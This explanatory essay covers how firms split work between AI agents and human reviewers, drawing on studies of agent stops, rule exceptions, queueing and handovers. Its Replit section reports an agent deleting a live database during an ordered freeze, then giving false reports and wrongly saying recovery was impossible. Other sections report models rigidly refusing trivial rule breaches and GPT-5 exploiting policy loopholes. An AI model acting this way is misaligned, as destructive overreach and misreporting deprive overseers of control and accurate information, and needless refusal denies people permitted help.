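Tests like these can't show how often agents ask in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for its programming agent, Claude Code, based on data from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic measured the length of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

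Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That would be a move from dividing the work by step toward dividing it by case, with both the user and the agent deciding what counts as an exception.

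Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found the agent slow or excessive (17%).

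That 32% gives a rough idea of the missed exceptions that users catch. If it applies equally to new and experienced users, users step in to correct or inform the agent in 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. In some of these turns, the agent could not have known that anything was missing. The figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody was watching for, and users who let the agent run without approving its actions are likely to overlook more of those.

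It is encouraging that Claude asks more questions as tasks get more complex, but an agent could do that and still ask the wrong ones. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and that product features may affect how often it stops. The data cover one company's product, mostly used for programming, where a user can run the result and see whether it works. A wrong refund or a badly worded letter is harder to spot.

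### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. After nine days, he told it to freeze the code, according to an article reproduced as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. When he came back, the agent had deleted his live database of business contacts.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to always show proposed changes before making them. Every change during the freeze was therefore an exception, so the agent did not need to judge how unusual the case was or how likely it was to be right.

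Asking would also have been far cheaper than a mistake. If a question to Lemkin cost $1 of his time and losing the database would have cost $100,000, the agent should have acted alone only if its chance of being right was above 0.99999. No test suggests that language models can estimate their accuracy that precisely. A firm is safer not giving an agent the power to delete a database than relying on it to stop.

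Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". The message is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin, so the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page describes the deletion as reported. But *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident.

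The agent also failed at the handover. By Lemkin's account, it had produced false reports and invented user data, and it told him he could not recover the database. Replit did recover the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. Anyone who takes over a case from an agent needs a log that the agent can't edit, since the agent's summary may contain the same errors that made the handover necessary.

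## Clear rules applied to cases they were not written for

The Replit agent broke a clear rule. An agent can also follow a clear rule exactly and produce the wrong result, because the person who wrote the rule did not foresee the case.

Suppose the invoice firm deducts 10% from the bill whenever goods arrive after the agreed date. A supplier's lorry arrives on time, but the firm's warehouse is closed for stocktaking, and the driver has to come back three days later. The order, delivery record and invoice all match. The agent applies the rule correctly and deducts the 10% with 99% confidence. But the firm caused the delay, so the manager who wrote the rule would probably want to pay the supplier in full.

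A better confidence estimate would not prevent this, because the agent estimates the probability that its decision follows the rule, while the threshold formula requires the probability that the decision is the one the firm would want. The two probabilities are the same for nearly every invoice. If the firm also checks the agent's work against the rule, it will count the reduced payment as correct, and the agent will look well calibrated.

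### Unusual data, unusual merits and unusual stakes

An invoice can contain unusual data, as when a salesman's hotel bill is handwritten in Icelandic. The system may misread the total, but once somebody has read the bill, it is easy to decide whether to pay it. A reasonable confidence estimate will be low, so the invoice goes to a clerk.

Every field on the invoice for the late delivery is ordinary. The case is unusual only because of why the lorry was late, which no field records.

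An invoice has unusual stakes if a mistake would do far more harm than usual. The firm might get a $300 bill for its warehouse's fire insurance, which lapses on Friday unless the firm pays by then. An agent that is 97% sure the bill is a duplicate would refuse it at the usual threshold of 0.90. But if a wrong refusal would cost the firm $40,000 on average, the threshold should be 0.9999. The agent's estimate may be accurate, but the usual threshold is based on the cost of wrongly refusing an ordinary invoice. The $5,000 limit doesn't help because the bill is small.

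A confidence test can catch most cases with unusual data, and a list of bills that must never go unpaid can catch many with unusual stakes. Neither helps with cases whose merits are unusual, where the agent has to recognise that the reason for a rule does not apply and then depart from the rule.

### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether language models apply clear rules to cases they were not written for. The paper first appeared in 2025, before the escalation thresholds of two of the three models were measured. They wrote ten short scenarios, each with a simple policy and a request that breaks it, and varied how badly the request breaks the policy over six levels. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has asked you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25.

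In December 2024, 303 American adults answered all ten scenarios online with a yes or no and a reason. Each person saw each scenario at one randomly chosen level, so about 50 people answered each of the 60 combinations of scenario and level. The researchers put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

| Policy | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
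| Stop at a red light | Someone ahead has fainted, and there are no other cars | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with $150 a month or less | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Accept returned shirts only in their original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

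The models refused almost everything. People refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models in all 60 combinations, Claude in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48. People also became more lenient as the breach got smaller, while the models mostly refused a one-cent excess as readily as a $15 one.

### Prompts, reasoning and training

DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of bringing the models' decisions closer to people's. They first told the models to decide by a particular ethical theory, which changed the justifications more than the answers. When they asked GPT-4o to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it refused to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset.

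Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. The researchers measured the gap between the percentage of people who refused each request and the percentage of model answers that refused it, then averaged the gap over all the combinations. For GPT-4o-mini, the average fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on people's answers worked much better:

| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
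|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Fifty explanations per scenario were enough to fine-tune GPT-4o, and what it learned from one scenario carried over to others. The researchers also shuffled the severity levels to check that the models had not just learned to answer yes more often. The fine-tuned models matched people's judgments much better when the levels were in the right order, so they had learned something about which breaches people excuse.

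DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people reason, not just what they decide. The table supports this for GPT-4o but not for Gemini, which did slightly better with answers alone. The GPT-4o figures are also less complete, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for at least half of the scenarios.

Closing the gap between a model's decisions and people's is also an odd goal for a firm. A model that matched people perfectly on the pizza order 10.01 miles away would deliver about six in ten identical orders and refuse the rest. If it always delivered instead, it would follow the majority and treat customers alike, but the gap would be 40 points.

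### Whether the majority was right

The survey respondents were laypeople who had not written the policies and bore none of the consequences of an exception. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policies more closely and that strictness may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences. In the food stamps scenario, for example, most people would help the family with $151 a month, but a counsellor who does so may be breaking the law.

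Small exceptions can also move a limit. If a pizza shop always delivers to 10.01 miles, that becomes its new limit, and a customer at 10.02 miles will soon ask for delivery. The torn shirt may not need an exception. It was already torn when the customer received it, so on a fair reading it is still in its original condition.

Some developers want agents to be stricter. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second model that reads a customer service agent's whole conversation and checks any change the agent tries to make, such as to a booking, against the company's written policy. If the agent has skipped a condition, the second model blocks the action and tells the agent what is missing. The firm in the late-delivery example might well want such a check, since most suppliers who deliver late have no good excuse.

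The more serious problem for dividing work by case is that the models could only grant or refuse, not ask. Someone in the shop would probably phone the friend about the flour. In the invoice office, asking a clerk about the late delivery costs $4, and the agent can see that the question is worth asking without knowing the right answer. A model that refuses when it cannot ask might escalate if it could.

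*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) adds escalation as a third choice, alongside complying with the rule and deviating from it. Each of its 1,200 business scenarios gives the model a goal, a situation and a rule that fits the situation badly. Most also add a pressure to break the rule, such as a threat from a big client. Advanced models often chose much as people did, except when breaking the rule would bring a personal reward, such as a bonus. In those cases people were more likely to break the rule, while the models kept to it.

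These results don't show that the third choice made the difference, because the models and scenarios also changed. Kawarada and colleagues stated the business goal in every scenario, which gave the model a reason to look beyond the rule.

### Replies and newer models

Stating the purpose of a rule may be a low-effort substitute for fine-tuning. *From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) responds to the first version of the exceptions paper with a prompt that makes the model separate the user's goal from the rule, decide whether the rule is a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of following and breaking it. GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 95% of scenarios with this prompt, 80% without it and 75% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

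There were only 20 scenarios, so the prompt's improvement was a net gain of three correct answers, and Khan alone decided which answers were correct. With the prompt, the model missed one scenario, a request to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had expected a yes, but treats the model's refusal as a kind of success.

Models seem able to recognise a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* describes experiments on cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, such as someone wearing brand-new shoes where shoes are banned to keep out dirt. According to the 2025 paper, earlier work found very high correlations between people's and models' judgements of whether someone had broken such rules. A model might understand the point of the $10 limit and still refuse to buy the flour, because judging whether someone broke a rule is a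 different task from deciding what to do about it.

The single-rule prompts may also have made the models look stricter than they would be at work, where an agent usually has a whole manual. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' judgements of 57 rules, each presented alone and then among the others. Depending on the model, judgements differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the models were generally more lenient with the full set. This leniency doesn't show good judgement about exceptions, because it extended to rules that should not bend, including one about staying within the agreed scope of autonomy.

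A firm could instead add each exception to the rule when it comes up, but this works only if the model applies the exceptions correctly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with exceptions to exceptions, such as a requirement from which some people are exempt unless something else cancels their exemption. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It repeated the seven wrong answers in all 70 retries, each time refusing someone who qualified. A prompt that told it to consider exemptions more carefully reduced the wrong refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals.

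By April the model offered under the same name got only about 1.5% of these cases wrong, although the developer had announced no new version. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as the alternative, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a firm that tested its agent in March would not have known that the agent's behaviour had changed.

Vaguer rules leave room for judgement but make decisions less consistent. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on 400 return requests built around unclear parts of Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". The models could refund, replace, refuse or escalate. All four chose the same outcome for only 4.2% of the requests. The same model often changed its answer on a second run, and people who judged a sample of the requests also disagreed substantially.

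Newer models can also be too inventive with clear rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines an airline benchmark in which one rule forbids changes to basic economy flights and another lets any passenger change cabin. A passenger could therefore upgrade first and then change the flight. GPT-5 tried such workarounds most often, while Kimi K2 Thinking usually refused them. A later version of the benchmark allowed the workaround in one task and forbade it in another, without changing the policy. GPT-5's workaround breaks no individual rule, so it is as literal as refusing the flour, though it helps the customer.

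### Unknown unknowns

Before firms used language models as agents, researchers studied a similar problem in simpler classifiers. They called errors made with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and those made with low confidence "known unknowns". Escalating cases that fall below a confidence threshold can catch only the known unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier learns to tell dogs from cats by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

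Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had earlier turned the search into a game in *Beat the Machine*. They paid people to submit examples that a model would get wrong, and paid more for worse failures. This works because people can imagine cases that are missing from the model's data, including types that have not happened yet, which a random check of past cases can't find.

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead searched existing cases, using a limited number of human checks. Their method groups confident decisions with similar features and scores, and first checks one case from each group. It then checks more cases from groups that have produced errors, while still sampling groups that have had few checks. Suppose the invoice office's 9,600 automated payments form 20 equal groups, and half the payments in one group are wrong, compared with 0.5% in the others. A hundred random checks would find about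 three errors. Once the search has found the bad group, about half the checks there would find one.

The method works only if errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish them. It would do no better than chance at finding the late delivery, because no field records that the warehouse was closed. The checker must also know more than the rule itself, because a clerk who only confirms that the goods came late will agree with the deduction.

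*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. It derives simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident decisions, then challenges workers to come up with a case that contradicts each one. A firm could do something similar with its written policies by paying clerks for each realistic invoice on which a rule gives a bad result, and a clerk might well have thought of the closed warehouse.

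### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud in benefit claims. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a state report that described the $47 million system as designed to run without human intervention. MiDAS approved and paid claims, then reversed its own approvals and demanded the money back.

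Many of the accusations came from comparing weekly claims with quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that is about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. The data and the arithmetic are correct, but the averaging rule assumes steady earnings. People who claim unemployment benefits have usually just stopped earning, so the rule failed on ordinary claimants as well as rare ones.

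The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also point to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% seems to apply to findings the system made without any staff involvement. Of about 28,000 cases in which staff had some part, the agency had checked 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

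Staff involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases could have differed from the start. But a bad rule, the averaging of wages, led to 72% of the reversals in the second group, even though an employee had handled each of those cases. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after it reached the claimant and learned something new, so asking first would have prevented those accusations.

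If the agency reversed the rest of the 28,000 at the same rate, about 13,300 of those findings were wrong. Adding 93% of the other 22,000 or so gives roughly 34,000 wrong findings out of 50,000, about two thirds. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That is probably too high, since the agency says all the cases together involved about 40,000 people, and it confirmed many of the findings.

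The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. The people it had accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

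## What happens when people receive only the exceptions

Most firms that divide work by case rely on people to settle what the machine can't, as Michigan's agency did after 2015. Those people often join a case halfway through, and they may receive cases faster than they can handle them.

### The Taobao experiment

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent on customer service chats at Taobao, its Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 647 remote freelancers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba used employee numbers to randomly assign 302 of the freelancers to work with the agent, while the other 345 worked without it. After a baseline period in the first two weeks of August, the agent ran for 17 days.

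Alibaba's system marked a chat beforehand as eligible for the agent if the customer had a standard problem that the agent could handle by following written procedures. People handled all other chats, about 94% of the total, in both groups. A worker supervised each chat the agent took and could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand the chat to that worker, one when the request went beyond the agent's abilities and the other when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful.

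The researchers measured how long chats lasted, how customers rated them from 1 to 5, and whether customers came back about the same problem within a week. Customers rated only 17% of chats.

| Effect of the agent on | All chats | Eligible chats | Chats people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Customer rating | +0.055 (not significant) | −0.412 | +0.091 |
| Customers who came back, in percentage points | +0.3 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

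Overall, the agent made the service slightly faster without a significant change in quality. Customers whose chats went to the agent were clearly less happy. They may also have come back more often. The increase was significant (2.5 points) when the researchers analysed the data by the hour, but not when they analysed it by the day.

### Two thirds of the standard chats went to a person

Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 of the agent's 11,507 chats to similar ones that people in the other group had handled from the start. Although the system had already sorted all of the agent's chats as standard, 65% of them ended up with a person.

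| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | no significant change |

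Wang and colleagues read the duration coefficients from a logarithmic model as percentages, which works only for small changes. The exact conversion gives durations about 50% longer for emotional escalations and about 48% shorter for chats that the agent finished alone.

When the problem was technical, people repaired the service completely, but the customer spent more time than if a person had answered first. Emotional escalations went worst, but they were few. When each type of chat is weighted by its share of the total, about two thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone. Wang and colleagues suspect the agent's style of communication, since those customers came back no more often than others. Neither the monitoring programs nor the workers detected a reason to step in.

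The comparison by escalation type is weaker than the comparison between the two groups of workers, because nobody assigned chats to a type at random. A customer who is about to lose his temper might do so with a person too, while many customers in the matched chats presumably stayed calm, even though those chats began with the same kind of problem and a similar first message. Some of the 0.928 points therefore probably reflects the customers rather than the handover. The same bias should have raised the ratings of the chats that the agent finished alone, since nothing in them set off an alarm, which makes their low ratings more striking.

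This system dates from 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since, so people would probably have to take over from a current one less often. Their behavior when they take over a chat that has already gone wrong is less likely to have changed.

### Late handovers

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat. Workers contributed a little over five exchanges after both emotional and technical escalations, but this was 43% of the exchanges on average in emotional cases and 65% in technical ones. The customer had therefore been through roughly seven exchanges with the agent before an emotional handover and three before a technical one.

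Workers also seem to have tried less hard after emotional escalations than after technical ones, sending 8.9 messages compared with 10.0. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the workers' messages and checked a sample against human graders. They found that workers took the initiative in 44% of emotional escalations and 57.5% of technical ones. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions in emotional escalations, though they showed as much empathy. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity of people who have come to believe that their actions make no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

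That is plausible, but the difference in effort is modest, and an angry customer may leave less room for questions. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for the chats they kept, but they appear to have earned only the rate for eligible chats. A worker therefore had little financial reason to spend ten minutes winning back a furious customer, although the same was true for technical escalations.

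Workers who stepped in before any alarm went off did better, with a smaller fall in ratings and perhaps fewer returning customers. They chose which chats to step into, so some of their advantage may come from picking the easier ones. A more sensitive alarm could bring workers in earlier, but it would also go off for customers who would have calmed down, and each needless escalation takes up a worker's time. A firm could instead give frustrated customers to specialists, but Lu points out that these workers would face negative emotions all the time.

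### The chats people kept

Ratings rose by 0.091 points on chats that did not involve the agent. Because these made up 94% of chats, the gain outweighed the loss of 0.412 points on the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same as the agent's share grew, they would cancel out at a share of about 18%, and beyond that the average rating would fall. The finding that quality did not change overall therefore depends on the agent's small share of chats.

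Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to attention. Workers usually handled about three chats at once, and those with the agent switched away from a kept chat slightly less often and spent six seconds less away from it, out of an average of 213. The explanation may be right, but the agent took little work off them. The 302 workers each supervised a little over two agent chats a day, out of about 34 chats in all, and the agent finished only about a third of those two alone. The quality bonus may also have led workers to give more attention to the chats they kept.

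### What has to travel with the case

Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat in which a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent checked and replied that there was no problem with the refund. The worker who took over asked the customer to wait, then asked them to confirm an order number. The customer confirmed it and repeated the amount paid, and the worker then found that the refund had left out a service fee. The customer was gracious about having to repeat themselves, but many people would not be.

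A person who takes over a case needs its history, the actions already taken and the reason for the escalation. If the invoice agent escalates a bill because the supplier's bank account has changed, the clerk should receive the invoice and the supplier's emails, not just a description of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original request word for word, since a summary can lose the detail that matters.

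The clerk also has to know what the agent has done. If the agent has already paid a deposit, a clerk who doesn't know this may pay the full amount as well. If it has emailed the supplier at the address on a forged invoice, any reply confirming the new account can't be trusted. The record should also include failed attempts, or the clerk will probably repeat them.

A clerk who is told why the invoice was escalated knows where to look, and can phone the supplier on a number from the old records. Without the reason, the clerk may spend six minutes adding up lines that were never in doubt. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, has the agent choose a category for the reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. A manager can then count the escalations in each category. Forty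 a day for insufficient evidence may mean that the agent lacks access to a database, and fixing that takes less work than handling forty invoices.

Summaries can also soften a rule. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies this in handovers between AI agents. One model reads the full record and finds, for example, that an approval is missing. Another step produces a handover note, and a separate model chooses an action from the note without seeing the full policy. If "do not pay until the buyer confirms" becomes "the buyer may wish to confirm", neither that model nor a clerk who reads only the summary can tell that the rule was firm.

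*Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on programming agents that take over interrupted tasks, includes a sample note that separates facts from opinions. The first part lists the changed files and the last test result, both taken from the system's records. The second part gives the previous agent's understanding of the problem, what it is unsure about and what it would do next. Separating the two would have helped with the Replit agent, which wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered. Recommending a next step is also risky, because a busy clerk may just accept it.

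Commercial products already pass on much of this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The documentation for these products describes no check that the person has understood the case.

People who receive only the exceptions need time to understand each case. If a clerk spends two minutes reading an invoice's history before the usual six minutes of work, 400 escalated invoices take 53 hours instead of 40.

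### How a queue grows

Suppose the invoice office employs six reviewers, who have 48 hours a day between them, and each escalated invoice takes six minutes in all.

| Share of 10,000 invoices escalated | Invoices for reviewers | Hours needed | Invoices left over each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 480 | 48 | 0 |
| 6% | 600 | 60 | 120 |

When the share of exceptions rises from 4% to 6%, the straight-through rate falls only from 96% to 94%, but the reviewers' work grows by half. After five days at 6%, 600 invoices are waiting. If the share then returns to 4%, the team has eight spare hours a day, enough to review 80 of the waiting invoices, so it needs seven and a half working days to catch up.

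Waiting times grow well before the team runs out of hours, because cases don't arrive at an even pace. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output. The average wait before anyone starts on a case is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s,

where ρ is the share of the team's time in use, s is the average time the team needs per case, and c² measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). Six reviewers who take six minutes per invoice finish one a minute on average, so s is one minute. If c² is 1, a steady flow of 400 invoices a day means an average wait of 5 minutes. At 450 the wait is 15 minutes, and at 470 it is 47.

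The wait also depends on how much review times vary, and they probably vary more for exceptions than for ordinary invoices. If every invoice took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait at 400 a day would be two and a half minutes. If nine in ten took three minutes and the rest took 33, the average would still be six minutes, but the wait would be about eight minutes. The formula treats the team as a single very fast reviewer, a simplification that Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge. In a real office, one clerk can be stuck on a hard invoice while the other five keep working, so variation has less effect.

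### Why exceptions arrive together

If each invoice had an independent 4% chance of being an exception, the daily number of exceptions would rarely fall outside 360 to 440 and would almost never exceed 480. Offices do have days with more than 480, because many exceptions share a cause. Suppose a supplier that sends 300 invoices a day changes its layout, and the machine can no longer read the total. All 300 become exceptions instead of the usual 12, and the queue receives 688 invoices. A new tax rule or a failed database can also cause many exceptions at once.

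Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model the most awkward common cause, a decline in the system's own accuracy, which they call reliability drift. During drift, a given confidence score carries a higher risk of error than before, so the system should send more cases to people. But the team is no larger, and each added case delays those behind it in the queue.

For this reason managers often lower the threshold when the queue is long, so that the system keeps more doubtful cases. This can be rational, as it was when the office had only five clerks. If each extra invoice sent to a clerk costs $4 in delays to other invoices on top of $4 in wages, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Wang and Rachev prove that in their model the best policy always escalates less as the backlog grows.

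However, some of the saved work comes back as complaints and corrections. In the earlier table of 10,000 decisions, that change saves 28 hours of review a day but lets through 41 more errors. If each error later takes half an hour to put right, the office loses more than 20 of those hours, and at 42 minutes per error it saves nothing. Bartolucci and Vivo include this kind of rework in their model. They also find that when work piles up, reviewers do best to check fewer of the AI's drafts, and to check the rest less thoroughly.

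Lowering the threshold is even riskier when drift caused the queue. Suppose the machine assigns a confidence of 0.85 to invoices in the new layout but is right only 60% of the time. At a threshold of 0.80 it pays them, with an expected loss of $16 each instead of the $6 that the score implies. Wang and Rachev's best policy therefore escalates more cases during drift and accepts a longer queue, which conflicts with the rule for a long backlog. When workload and drift are high enough in combination, no threshold can keep errors within the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. Their model also assumes that the manager knows when drift has begun, but in most offices the first sign of it would be the queue.

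What happens to a case while it waits also matters. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the firm must add staff, escalate fewer cases or block that kind of action. If nobody can answer in time, the system must treat the action as refused. Refusal is a sensible default for most invoices, since a supplier can usually wait a day, but it is harder to apply to a car in the middle of traffic, which may not be able to wait safely.

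### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for an answer.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

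The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not go on without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some were caused by traffic or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights. A few accounts of the evening give the number of stops, more than 1,500, as the number of stalled cars.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, the total would have been 117 hours, or an hour and 40 minutes for each of 70 people, which should have been manageable over the afternoon and evening. Either the requests came in a short burst or they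 took much longer than a minute, but Waymo has published neither their number nor their length. The stationary cars probably added to the problem by blocking streets that other cars needed to use.

Waiting was cautious for each car but harmful when many cars did it at once. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, says that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's phone line for emergency services also backed up. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that a city 911 dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires operators to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

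Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A needless request from a small fleet takes a few seconds of an assistant's time. But when hundreds of cars send requests during the same blackout, a car that needs help waits behind others that don't.

The company has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a whole district as without power, so that cars there account for the outage and send fewer requests. Waymo has said less about staffing, and at the hearing its representative could not say how many people it had hired to handle surges.

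Marking the district gives the cars information that should improve their judgement, whereas lowering the threshold would make them accept more risk at every junction. The marking also lets one person answer a question once, instead of people answering it separately for hundreds of cars. The invoice office could treat the supplier's new layout the same way. If one clerk spends an hour teaching the machine where to find the total, nearly all of that supplier's 300 invoices leave the queue, and they would otherwise have taken the reviewers 30 hours.

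## Finding errors among the cases no person sees

A manager can see an exception queue grow, but not the wrong decisions among the automated cases. If the machine in the invoice office pays 192 of its 9,600 invoices wrongly, the clerks still receive their 400 exceptions and the straight-through rate is still 96%.

### What the clerks' answers leave out

Suppose the clerks find that 260 of the 400 escalated invoices needed a person and 140 were routine. The office then knows that 35% of its escalations were unnecessary. If the 192 wrong payments were also exceptions, the machine caught only 260 of 452 exceptions, or 58%. But it appears to have caught them all, because the office knows only about the 260 it escalated.

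Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded right answer for a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear after being granted bail only if the judge grants it. The defendants whose behaviour is known are therefore not a random sample of all defendants.

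Medical researchers ran into the same problem decades earlier. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having a disease, a study of those patients gives a distorted estimate of how well a cheaper test works. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces this "verification bias" to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. It also cites a 2023 finding that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate its performance among the patients it is meant for.

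D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the core of the problem to the data, which come from the same decision system that people want to improve. In the invoice office, the machine's own confidence determines which of its decisions a clerk checks.

### Retraining on the escalated cases

Retraining the machine only on the clerks' answers can make it worse. Say 100 escalated invoices a day have no order number and the clerks approve 95 of them. After retraining, the machine gives such invoices a confidence of 0.95 and pays them. At first this is the right decision, since the office saves $400 a day in wages and loses $200 in wrong payments. But the clerks no longer see these invoices. If fraudsters discover this and the share of bad ones rises to 20%, the office loses $800 a day in wrong payments, with no change in the machine's confidence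 or the clerks' queue.

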